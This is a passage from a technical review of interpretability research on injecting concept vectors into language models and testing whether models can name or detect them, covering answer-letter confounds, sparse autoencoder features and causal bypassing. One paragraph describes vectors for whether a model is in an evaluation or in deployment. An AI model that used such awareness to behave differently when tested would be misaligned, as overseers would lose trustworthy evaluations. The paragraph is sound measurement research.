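The engineer and chef prompts differ in one detail and list the same options, but a model that answers correctly is about to write "A" after one and "C" after the other. The vector from taboo to expected could therefore encode the judgment, the answer letters, or both.

To separate these, Gao and colleagues kept the vector fixed and changed what the letters stood for. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes the judgment should favour A over B, while one that encodes the letters should still favour C over A. The test used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The scores below are average changes in log-likelihood (the log of the probability the model assigns to an answer), after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

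| Lettering | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Same as during extraction | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Five other letterings | 3.00 to 4.13 | −0.97 to 2.18 |

The letter effect was larger under all five new letterings, even with thousands of training pairs. It was weaker but still present when the options were labelled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, so the vectors did more than promote the literal letters A, B and C.

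Most of this effect came from a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues found the directions at that layer that the models' choice between letters was most sensitive to. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%.

The letter effect fell by 98.3% when Gao and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen the question and options. The effect on the judgment did not rise, and was small at both positions. Recording earlier can therefore remove a confound without producing a vector that matches its label.

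The result doesn't hold everywhere. In a larger test on NormBank that also varied the order of the options, Qwen2.5-7B followed the judgment more than the letters. The four models on average did the same with Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good. The Social Chemistry vectors came from earlier layers in three of the four models, which may partly explain this, since the letter effect on NormBank exceeded the judgment effect only in layers past the middle.

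Balancing the answer letters addresses the confound more directly than adding pairs does. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) presents two options in both orders and averages the contrasts. If the correct answer is A in one order and B in the other, the letter component has opposite signs in the two contrasts and cancels in the average.

### Concepts without a name

"Betrayal" and "recursion" are ordinary words, so an experimenter could build their vectors with either method. Contrasting texts are needed when the concept is a property of the text (such as capital letters), a situation the model is in, or a way of behaving (such as flattering the user). Lindsey also suggests extending injection tests to whole propositions and to preferences, which a prompt that begins "Tell me about" can only present as topics.

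One such situation is an evaluation, as opposed to deployment with real users. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) describes mean-difference vectors for this situation, built from 204 contrasting prompts. Recording activations at a fixed position often captured padding or the end-of-sequence token rather than anything about evaluation. The researchers therefore recorded at the parenthesis that closes the chosen answer option, just after the model has processed the answer. The activation there can also encode the answer letter, so the letters would have to be balanced across the two sides of the contrast.

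The lack of a single name also makes the reader's answers harder to grade. For a vector from evaluation minus deployment, "a test", "being watched" and "an exam question" might all seem correct, but a reader could give the last answer because the evaluation prompts look like exam questions. These cases are easier to tell apart if the experimenter lists beforehand the acceptable answers and the answers that each likely confound would produce.

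## Vectors from sparse autoencoder features

Word-prompt vectors and contrast vectors start from a concept the experimenter chooses. A sparse autoencoder instead extracts thousands of vectors from ordinary text, and someone then has to work out which concept, if any, each one stands for.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model seems to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so it can't give each concept a direction at right angles to all the others. At any one token, though, only a few of these concepts are relevant. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore approximates an activation x as a fixed vector plus a few directions from a long list:

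x ≈ b + Σ f_i d_i

Each item on the list is a *feature*, with a direction d_i, usually of length one, and an activation f_i, which is zero or positive. A feature *fires* when f_i is above zero. One SAE for Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 features, and only a tiny fraction fire at any one token.

If a "bread" feature has activation 6 and a "recipe" feature has activation 2, then x ≈ b + 6d_bread + 2d_recipe. To inject the concept of bread, the experimenter adds αd_bread. The experimenter doesn't subtract a baseline average, because b and the features that are almost always active can account for what activations have in common.

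The first half of the network, the encoder, computes the activations. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds x from them:

f_i = σ(e_i · x + c_i)

x̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Here e_i is the feature's encoder direction, c_i is a bias and σ is a function that turns low values into zero. Training adjusts all the directions and biases to reduce a loss, which *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives as ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i|. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalizes using many features. Neither term measures whether a feature matches a concept, so a feature can represent a word, a topic, a punctuation habit or nothing recognizable.

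### Two directions for every feature

Each sparse autoencoder feature has an encoder direction e_i, which determines when the feature fires, and a decoder direction d_i, which determines what an injection adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes the encoder direction as reading from the residual stream and the decoder direction as writing to it.

The encoder and decoder directions tend to differ when features overlap. Suppose a model has two coordinates, with decoder directions d_bread = (1, 0) and d_cake = (0.8, 0.6). Ignoring b, a text about cake alone might give the activation 5d_cake = (4, 3). If the encoder used d_bread to detect bread, it would compute 4 for this text, a false positive. The encoder direction e_bread = (1, −4/3) avoids this error because its dot product with d_bread is 1 and with d_cake is 0. But e_bread is 53 degrees away from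 d_bread, and injecting it would add 2.8d_bread and subtract 2.2d_cake instead of adding only bread.

*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a gap of this size in real SAEs, which were trained on text embeddings (vectors that summarize whole passages). The average cosine similarity between a feature's two directions was 0.57, which corresponds to an angle of about 55 degrees. The directions were further apart for features with close neighbours. But Liu and Deng found the two directions closely aligned in SAEs for Gemma 2.

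Experimenters who ask a reader to name a feature normally inject d_i. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026) uses d_i because it directly represents a direction in activation space. However, the feature's label usually comes from texts that activate the feature, and which texts do so depends on e_i. In that case, experimenters inject d_i but grade the answer against a description of e_i.

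In an extreme case, a feature's decoder direction can match a concept while its encoder almost never fires for that concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) explains that this happens in SAEs that keep only the largest few activations, because other features usually have larger activations. Someone who looked only at the texts where the feature fires would miss the concept.

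### Choosing a feature for a concept

An experimenter who wants a "bread" vector has to choose among these features. The easiest way is to search for "bread" in the labels on Neuronpedia, a public site that hosts labels and example texts for many open SAEs. If the label is wrong, the vector may not represent bread.

Another way to choose a feature is to run texts about bread through the model and take the feature that fires most, or much more on these texts than on others. That feature might instead represent food, recipes or the letters of the word. Its activity also doesn't show what injecting it would do. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that choosing the features that scored highest on such statistics was not the best way to steer a model. Features with directions close to that of a probe, a classifier trained to recognize the concept,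 often steered about equally well.

An experimenter with a concept vector v can look for features similar to it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) took the 16 encoder directions with the largest dot product with an injected contrast vector, then had GPT-5-mini judge whether the features' descriptions fitted the concept. Comparing v with encoder directions finds features that v would tend to activate, while comparing it with decoder directions finds features that would act like v when injected. In the two-coordinate example, a vector along d_cake has a dot product of 0 with e_bread but 0.8 with d_bread. Either way, if v contains a confound, the search can return a feature for the confound.

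The most direct way is to inject each candidate and see what the model writes. This takes more computation, but it tests the direction the experimenter will use.

### Input features and output features

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured what activates a feature separately from how it affects the model's output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for d_i. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The *output score* is roughly how much amplifying the feature after the prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of the best-ranked token on the list.

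In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and features in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both.

One layer-8 feature activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". In a naming test, a reader that answered "school" would fail, even though the answer describes the effect of the injection well. A layer-22 feature had the opposite profile. Amplifying it made the model write about hair, although the tokens that activated it most were not words for hair.

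Features with high scores on both measures can mislead too. One had "contact" at the top of its list, but amplifying it produced "lenses".

Discarding features with low output scores made steering more successful. The average number of listed tokens per generated text rose from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 at the strictest threshold. Some of this gain comes from using the same token list for both the output score and the measure of success. A more independent check used AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model grades the text on concept, fluency and instruction-following. In Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 (about 1.9 times) and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31 (about 1.2 times). Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores in the original AxBench paper.

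This filter keeps the features that most directly promote particular tokens. That is a drawback in a naming test, because those features are also the most likely to cause word leakage.

Liu and Deng found a similar progression in Llama 3.1 8B. The share of features whose decoder direction promotes a coherent group of tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. Early features were instead tied to input tokens through their encoder directions. Liu and Deng also switched off features that promote a coherent group of tokens in Llama and Gemma 2 9B. This typically changed the logit of the top token by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of matched size.

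Arad and colleagues' input score may not work for Llama, though. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, so the logit lens can show which input word an early feature responds to. Llama 3.1 8B uses a different matrix for each, and Liu and Deng could interpret its early features only with the input matrix.

The distinction also affects how to write labels. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compared labels based on the texts that activate a feature with labels based on the feature's effects. A language model was given a label and three sets of generated texts, one produced by amplifying the labelled feature and two by amplifying other features. It had to pick the set that matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

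For residual-stream SAEs in Gemma 2, labels from activating texts succeeded 49.2% of the time, compared with 56.5% for labels from the logit lens and 54.9% for labels from the tokens whose logits changed most when the feature was amplified. Labels from activating texts were usually better at predicting what makes a feature fire, and combining the sources gave the best results on both tests.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features where both had passed the tests. The labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the rest, one label was more general than the other, or the two described different parts of the same behaviour. For example, one feature fires on text about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A reader that answered "war" would be right about the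 output, but a grader with the label "business competition" might reject the answer.

### When the label is wrong

Researchers usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that activate the feature most and asking what those texts have in common. *SAEVerbalizer* reports a manual check of this method on 200 random features from a layer-31 SAE for Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the texts had no coherent pattern. The Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 of the other 45, so only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and an accurate label. If an experimenter drew features at random from this SAE and scored the model's answers against their labels, most trials would have no sound correct answer.

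Other labels are too vague to test a reader. Pepper and colleagues found the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet" on 51 different features. A reader could answer "code" for all of them and seem to succeed. To evaluate a label, they had a language model write texts that fit it and counted how many activated the feature. For one of the 51 features, the shared label scored 2%, while their own reader's description, event listeners and callback functions, scored 100%.

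That reader was an unmodified Llama model with a small trained *adapter*, a function that transforms each vector before injection. The adapter was trained on existing labels, but the reader's descriptions were often better than those labels. On Llama 3.3 70B, the descriptions scored 69.7%, compared with 50.0% for the labels and 60.4% when the labels came with paraphrases to choose from. A trained reader can apparently average out some of the errors in individual labels. In the 8B model, only 30 of 4,541 features went from a label that never worked to a description that worked every time.

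He et al. found a similar error in Neuronpedia's description of a Gemma 2 9B feature. Neuronpedia described the feature as representing coding syntax related to web development, but a text written to fit that description did not activate it. The explainer that He et al. trained identified the feature as the Dart programming language. A text based on this answer activated the feature more strongly than any text in its Neuronpedia record.

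Even a label that passes these checks may describe only when the feature fires. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) injected features at a range of strengths. One Gemma 2 2B feature had a label about AI self-disclaimers, such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". When they subtracted it at strength 200, the share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. The text stayed fluent, and the share of replies written in a collective "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%, an effect the label does not describe.

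In Qwen3-1.7B, adding a similar feature replaced many of the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, so a reader could reasonably answer "contemplation" instead of the label. But only 12 of 96 replies at that strength were free of heavy repetition, and a screen of 50 Qwen features found no other clear switch. These cases show that the best name for a feature can depend on the strength and sign of the injection, but they don't show how often this happens.

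When a reader's answer conflicts with the feature's label, the experimenter can write texts to fit each description and see which one better predicts when the feature fires. The experimenter can also inject the feature during unrelated prompts to see which description better fits its effect.

### Training a verbalizer on features

SAEVerbalizer trained a reader model to name a feature from its decoder direction alone. The main version injected this direction, d_i, at layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, over the last four tokens of the instruction. The injected vector was 20% as long as the average residual stream vector there. SAEVerbalizer trained only the later layers to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label.

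Because many labels are poor, a second language model, Qwen3-30B, filtered them. It kept a label only if the activating texts shared a clear pattern and the label described that pattern specifically. The same model later judged whether the verbalizer's answers agreed with the labels of features left out of training.

| Training examples | Features with good labels | Features with the best labels | Low-numbered features with the best labels |
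|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 36.4% | 41.3% | 74.0% |
| 12,000 | 48.1% | 49.2% | 80.5% |
| 48,000 | 52.3% | 56.1% | 80.5% |

This SAE's training method prioritizes the low-numbered features. The verbalizer also worked on a separate SAE for the same layer, so it had not simply memorized one list of features. It agreed with the labels for 64.4% of that SAE's well-labeled features.

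The judge scored leniently, accepting synonyms, broader or narrower concepts and strong associations, so "food" could count as correct for "bread". The filter also removed features without a clear pattern, so the scores don't apply to a feature chosen at random. The creators also point out that an answer that agrees with a label may not be right.

With 12,000 training examples, agreement on features with good labels was 48.1% at layer 16 and 24.5% at layer 53. Features that directly promote tokens are most common in late layers, so if promoting tokens were enough to produce the right name, agreement should have been higher at layer 53. But injecting at a late layer also leaves the verbalizer fewer layers to train, and each layer has its own SAE, so the comparison can't show whether token promotion is enough.

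An ordinary model may be able to interpret features despite the very low scores without training. In Pepper and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B without an adapter produced descriptions that scored 48.1%, almost as high as the existing labels, though these tests used a different scoring method and prompt and the best of six injection strengths. For a smaller Llama model, they found that about 85% of their best adapter's improvement in prediction loss came from one learned vector that was the same for every feature. That vector can't carry information about any particular feature, so much of the training seems to teach the model what kind of answer to give.

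### One spelling or several features

Some features respond to a particular string of letters. One fires on "gu" at the start of unrelated words such as "guarana" and "gucci". Neuronpedia labeled another "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but its most activating token was always "forever", and SAEVerbalizer answered "forever". The answer "eternity" would have matched the label but described something broader than the feature responds to. "Forever" is accurate, but it doesn't show whether SAEVerbalizer recovered a meaning or a spelling.

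The tokens a feature promotes can help tell these possibilities apart. Liu and Deng list one Gemma 2 feature that promotes words for "your" in English, Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, so it is not tied to one spelling. Another promotes "ex", "EX" and "exh", which have little in common except their letters.

A concept can also be spread over several features. In *feature splitting*, a larger SAE replaces one general feature with several narrower ones. In *feature absorption*, a general feature stops firing on some examples of its concept because a more specific feature covers them. A bread feature might not fire on "baguette" because a baguette feature already includes the information about bread. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen review earlier work that found no basic set of features that stays the same across SAE sizes. A vector labelled "bread" may therefore cover more or less of the concept depending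 on which SAE it came from.

SAEVerbalizer gave two features nearly the same name, "lessons learned" and "lessons", although they point in very different directions (their cosine similarity is 0.09). A correct name therefore doesn't identify a unique direction, or show that the named feature contains everything the model represents about lessons.

An experimenter can inject several features together. SAEVerbalizer injected a feature for love and enthusiasm with one for coffee, each at half strength, and the model answered "love of coffee". This is a selected example, but it suggests that a model could also name a concept injected as the sum of its component features.

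Injecting features one at a time can miss effects that they have as a group. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three Qwen features related to philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them at strength 500 left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at that strength replaced the content with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 replies. Suppressing five other sets of three features, matched for the size of the injection, produced no such codes in 360 replies.

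### Decomposing and cleaning contrast vectors

If an SAE can split an activation into features, it might seem able to reveal what a contrast vector contains. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, showed why feeding the vector straight into the encoder gives misleading results. They made a contrast vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in Gemma 2 2B. Its strongest features were almost the same as those for a vector of zeros:

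| Feature | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

A zero vector contains no concept, so its feature activations come entirely from the encoder's biases. The contrast vector was much shorter than a normal activation, so the biases outweighed it. Making it longer doesn't solve the problem, because the biases are there to offset large components that normal activations contain on almost any text, and the subtraction that produces a contrast vector removes those components.

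The other difficulty is the sign. For positive texts P and negative texts N, the mean difference is approximately

v ≈ Σ (f̄_i,P − f̄_i,N) d_i

where f̄_i,P and f̄_i,N are the feature's average activations on the two sets. The coefficient is negative for any feature that fires more on N. This was true of 51.2% of the features that fired on the corrigibility prompts, but an encoder can't output a negative number. It can also replace a negative coefficient with a positive one for an unrelated feature that points in nearly the opposite direction. Word-prompt vectors are differences too, so the same problems should affect them.

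Mayne and colleagues suggested encoding the activations from each text before subtracting. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) also do this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, but to improve the vector. Their method, SDCV, finds the k features that best separate the positive texts from the negative ones, favouring features that vary little within each set. It multiplies those features' activations by a factor m, rebuilds the model's activations, adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error, and computes the mean difference as usual.

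In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the steering success of mean-difference vectors for all six concepts tested. The gains ranged from 2 percentage points for corrigibility to 16 for political speech. Each concept had 50 prompts, so a 2-point gain is one reply. Zhao and colleagues also searched over many values of k and m, which could explain some of the smaller gains. They measured only steering and did not test whether a reader can name the cleaned vectors more easily.

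"Denoising" is a slightly misleading name for what the method does to the vector. Because the reconstruction error goes back in, the new vector is

v′ = v + (m − 1) Σ_{i in top k} (f̄_i,P − f̄_i,N) d_i

Amplifying the selected features keeps everything else in the original vector. This makes random variation smaller by comparison, but it also enlarges any confound that separates the two sets well. For example, if all the positive texts are questions, a feature for question marks would rank near the top. An experimenter can look for such features before amplifying them, preferably by reading the texts that activate them, since the labels may be wrong.

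## How the target word can pass from the vector into the answer

Word leakage, in which a reader produces the target word without interpreting the concept, can happen by three plausible routes:

- a direct push, where the vector raises the logit of "bread" through the unembedding;
- stored spelling, where the vector carries a trace of the token "bread" that later layers can copy;
- a readied intention, where the vector carries the model's preparation to talk about bread.

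One vector can use several routes at once, and a correct answer looks the same whichever route produced it.

### A direct push on the word's logit

*Verbalizability* measures how hard a vector pushes on its own name. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* defines it as

verbalizability(v) = max over t of v · W_U[t]

Here W_U[t] is the row of the unembedding that scores token t, and t runs over the single-token spellings of the concept's name, such as "Bread" and "bread", with or without a leading space. In that study, 81 of the 500 concepts had no single-token spelling and therefore no score.

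Suppose the residual stream has only three coordinates. The first carries the word "bread", the second carries its meaning and the third carries something unrelated. The concept vector is v = (2, 1, 0) and the unembedding row for "bread" is (0.8, 0.1, 0). Then

v · W_U[bread] = 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0 = 1.7

At strength α = 2, the injection adds 3.4 to the logit of "bread". If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds of "bread" by e^3.4, or about 30. The meaning part alone, (0, 1, 0), has a score of 0.1, so it adds 0.2 to the logit and multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

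What a factor of 30 does to the reply depends on how likely the word already was:

| Probability of "bread" without injection | With v | With the meaning part alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.0012% |
| 1% | 23% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 77% | 12% |

The target word can pass from the vector into the answer especially easily in forced identification. Almost any noun could follow "The thought is about", so a vector that makes "bread" more likely can determine the answer. The same increase would leave "bread" improbable in the middle of a sentence about tax law.

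The calculation leaves out the layers between the injection and the output, which can strengthen the vector, cancel it or change its direction. It also leaves out the final normalization, in which the model divides the residual stream by the typical size of its coordinates before applying the unembedding. If that divisor is 10, the push shrinks from 3.4 to 0.34 and the factor from 30 to 1.4.

The normalization matters a great deal in real models. Word-prompt vectors from layer 37 of Gemma 3 27B have an average length of 4,664. If a vector of that length has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with an unembedding row of length one, its verbalizability is about 47. At strength 4, the simple formula would add about 187 to the logit, which is unrealistically large. Verbalizability can help compare vectors from the same layer, but it doesn't predict the odds of an answer.

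A direct push also requires the vector to be present where the model predicts the word. In Lindsey's test the injection continues through the whole reply, so it pushes on "bread" at every step. Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected only at the last prompt token, where the model predicts the first token of its reply. In a reply such as "I detect an injected thought about anger", the vector can't push directly on "anger", and the information has to get there through attention. Their trained Gemma 2 9B still named 78.2% of concepts it had not seen in training, so a model can learn to name concepts without a direct push on the name.

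### What happens to the push in practice

A model can mention an injected concept even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When Lindsey injected concept vectors during unrelated yes-or-no questions, Opus 4.1 mentioned the concept more often as the injection strength increased. In another trial, with an "ocean" vector, the model used the word without any sign of recognizing the injection. It denied detecting an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

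But a vector can also affect a model without making it say the word. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (November 2026) tested this with vectors for 53 mathematical concepts. The researchers injected each vector while the model answered prompts unrelated to the concept. The model then reread its own text without the injection, and the researchers measured how far its activations pointed along the concept vector. This measure moved in the expected direction for 36 of the 53 concepts in R1-Qwen-7B and for 48 in the larger R1-Qwen-32B. In the 7B model, the concept's name appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without the injection.

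These effects were small, and stronger injections might have produced the names. The prompts also made the names very unlikely, as in the top row of the table above. Injecting a broader concept did change how often its name appeared when the text was already about a related, narrower concept.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa measured what the later layers do to a vector by comparing the vector injected at layer 28 of their trained Gemma 2 9B with the change it caused at the last layer, 41. An affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a fixed shift) predicted this change well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.85 on held-out concepts. Simply rescaling the injected vector gave 0.44, so the layers turn the vector far from its original direction.

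For "anger", they multiplied both the original vector and the predicted change at the last layer by the unembedding:

| Token | Original vector | Predicted change at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | −1.7 | +95.8 |
| "detect" | −7.3 | +23.2 |
| "No" | 0.0 | −155.9 |

The original vector hardly favors "Yes" or "detect", so its direct effect on the output wouldn't make the model report an injection. The later layers turn it into a vector that does favor these words. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also conclude that these layers suppress the concept's identity, but they give no score for the token "anger", so their scores support only the conclusion about detection. They had trained this model to answer "Yes, I detect", and a model without that training may transform the vector differently.

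### Spelling stored at the word's own token

To predict text, a language model has to represent both what a word means and how it is written. If it stores these separately, a concept vector recorded at the word could carry both, and the model could name the word from its spelling without using its meaning.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that models copy whole words and single tokens with different attention heads, the separate units within the attention mechanism. To find heads that copy whole words, they used words of several tokens, such as "waxwing", which Llama 2 7B splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took a head's output from a prompt in which the word had appeared earlier and put it into a prompt in which it had not, at the position just before "w". They checked whether this made the model more likely to predict "ax" after "w".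 A head with this effect probably carries the whole word, since a head that copied a single token would only make "w" more likely. To find heads that copy single tokens, they used random tokens and measured the effect on the next token.

They then disabled each group by replacing each head's output with its average. Without the token heads, Llama 2 7B could no longer copy nonsense strings, but it could still translate words and give synonyms. Without the concept heads, it got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense strings. With either group disabled, the model could still copy ordinary English words, because it could copy them by spelling or by meaning. With 32 token heads disabled, it paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat exactly.

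The concept heads' output isn't specific to one language. Feucht and colleagues took the output from a Spanish-to-Italian translation of "child" and inserted it into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt about another word. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child".

A follow-up looked for the same separation in the recorded activations. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built a "concept lens" for Llama 2 7B from the 80 strongest concept heads:

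L = Σ O_h V_h

For each head h, V_h determines what the head reads from an activation, and O_h determines what it writes back. Multiplying an activation by L therefore mainly keeps what these heads would copy. The 80 strongest token heads give a "token lens" in the same way.

The test was whether adding and subtracting word vectors captures the relations between words. For capital cities, Athens − Greece + China should be closer to Beijing than to any other word in the set. The nearest word was correct 47% of the time with unmodified activations and 80% with the concept lens. The token lens worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

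The separation isn't perfect. Both lenses could turn singular nouns into plurals, which involves both meaning and spelling. With 80 heads, each lens uses all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, so neither strictly discards any information. But accuracy held up when the researchers kept only the 256 strongest directions, which suggests that each kind of information takes up a small part of the space.

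A vector recorded at "bread" therefore probably contains a part that token heads can copy. If the experimenter injects the vector over an earlier sentence, those heads might carry "bread" to the answer almost as if the word had been in the prompt. Nobody has shown this in an injection test. One reason to doubt it is that token heads usually copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and an injection doesn't by itself create such an occurrence.

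In the earliest layers, a concept vector that stores the target word's spelling can also directly raise that word's score in the output. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, so the vector that enters its first layer for "bread" is, apart from scale, the one used to score "bread" at the end. A concept vector recorded there has high verbalizability almost by construction.

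### A readied intention to talk about the word

Lindsey describes a thought experiment in which someone asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that drive it to say "love". The model might begin "I am thinking about", as it would in any reply to that question, and then complete the sentence with "love". The answer would be accurate, but the model would not have recognized anything about its own state before saying the word.

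An intention to say a word can also change the words several tokens before it, so that the word fits when it comes. Derek, a commenter on *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, points out that mild steering toward "ocean" can produce a sentence about walking on the beach and looking at the ocean, rather than "Ocean ocean waves ocean". Verbalizability can miss this, because a vector that creates such an intention doesn't have to raise the logit of "ocean" right away.

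Vectors recorded at the end of "Tell me about X." are the obvious candidates for carrying an intention to say X. Lindsey's planted-word experiment is consistent with such an intention, but the word's meaning alone may have been enough to produce the result.

### Which routes each recipe opens

| Vector | Direct push | Stored spelling | Readied intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-prompt, last prompt token | likely in late layers | possible, if attention has copied it there | likely |
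| Word-prompt, the word's own tokens | likely in the first layers if the model shares its matrices | likely, most of all in early layers | less likely |
| Contrast | depends on the texts | likely if one side contains the word and the recording covers it | likely if the prompt asks for the word |
| SAE feature | likely for features that promote tokens | likely for features tied to one spelling | possible |

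For word-prompt vectors, the most direct evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations*, where the small part of each vector built from token directions was enough for the model to name the concept. Those directions make a token more likely now or later, so they could work through a direct push, an intention, or both.

Contrast vectors vary the most in whether they could carry the target word. The "all caps" vector comes from a text that needn't mention capital letters, so it may not carry the target word at all. The "recursion" vector from Hahami and colleagues includes activations from the word's own tokens, so it may carry the word's spelling. The Hangman vectors may include a plan to say the answer. The best evidence that a contrast vector can include such a plan is Gao and colleagues' finding that their vectors followed the answer letter more than the judgment, but nobody has run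 the same experiment with concept names.

Arad and colleagues, and Liu and Deng, measured the direct push from SAE features and found it mostly in late layers. The evidence on spelling comes from individual features, such as the one that fires on "gu". Features aren't built from a prompt that could lead the model to prepare a reply, but a feature that fires just before a model says "bread" might still represent the intention to say it.

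### Naming and detection peak in different layers

If a model names concepts mainly because the vector directly raises the probability of the target word, naming should work best with late injections, because few layers remain to alter the vector. Detection should depend more on the remaining layers, because the model needs them to recognize the injection and answer "yes".

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports this pattern for 500 word-prompt vectors in Gemma 3 27B. The detection rate peaked for injections in the middle layers, while the forced identification rate rose toward the late layers. The two rates were positively correlated across concepts only for injections in the middle-to-late layers. Lindsey similarly found that injections past the best layer sometimes made Opus 4.1 mention the concept without recognizing an injected thought.

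Interventions inside Gemma also separate the model's ability to detect an injection from its ability to name the concept. Macar and colleagues identified 200 features that promote the answer "No" and that an injection normally suppresses. When they reset these features to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%, but forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

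The rise in naming fits word leakage, but it doesn't show which route caused it. The experimenters recorded each vector in the same layer where they injected it, so the vectors injected in later layers also had different contents. At the last prompt token, a recording from a later layer probably includes more of the model's preparation for its reply. Injecting a prepared intention to say the word would then raise naming just as directly making the word more likely would.

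Other results suggest that leaving fewer layers after the injection isn't always an advantage. In SAEVerbalizer, answers agreed with feature labels about half as often at layer 53 as at layer 16. Macar and colleagues trained a single extra vector that, when always present, improved forced identification by 21.9 percentage points on held-out concepts. It helped identification over a narrower band of layers than it helped detection, which they take to mean that naming depends more on the layers that follow. Naming therefore seems to involve some processing of the vector, even if much of the answer comes from the word itself.

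### Causal bypassing

Introspection tests usually change something inside a model and check whether its self-report changes too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that this isn't enough to show introspection, because the change might produce an accurate report by a path that doesn't go through the state being reported. They call this *causal bypassing*.

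One of their examples is a model fine-tuned to take risks. The training might also teach it the fact "I am risk-seeking". The model would then keep repeating that fact even if it stopped seeking risks, so its report wouldn't depend on the trait. Similarly, in an injection test, a model might say it is thinking about bread only because the bread vector makes it talk about bread.

Morris and Plunkett consider detection much less vulnerable than naming because a vector made from capital letters has no obvious way to directly produce a report of an injection. Macar and colleagues give much the same reason. Hahami and colleagues left naming out of their tests because it is open to causal bypassing.

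Derek objects that an intention to talk about the concept could also produce the "yes". Derek imagines a playwright who has bet $1,000 on working the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a neuroscientist stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes only so that the patient can then describe an aardvark.

Morris and Plunkett accepted the point and added a note to their post. Lindsey responded with the version of the test that lets the model talk about any concept if it detects nothing. Derek called the result decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation but still wanted more experiments. Morris and Plunkett's side also proposed a harder test, in which the prompt says that some trials contain thoughts about one concept, but the experimenter injects a different one. If the model were biased toward mentioning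 the injected concept, that bias would then favor answering no.

Fonseca Rivera and Africa ran a similar test. They told their trained Gemma 2 9B that they were injecting one concept while they injected a different one, and it named the injected concept in 89% of trials. However, their training data included such mismatches, so the result is weak evidence of what an untrained model would do.

Detection can also go wrong for a reason unrelated to the target word, because an injection may push the model toward "YES" even on unrelated questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami and colleagues compared the logits of "YES" and "NO" after an injection. At their strongest setting in the first layer, the gap moved toward "YES" by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations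 of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999.

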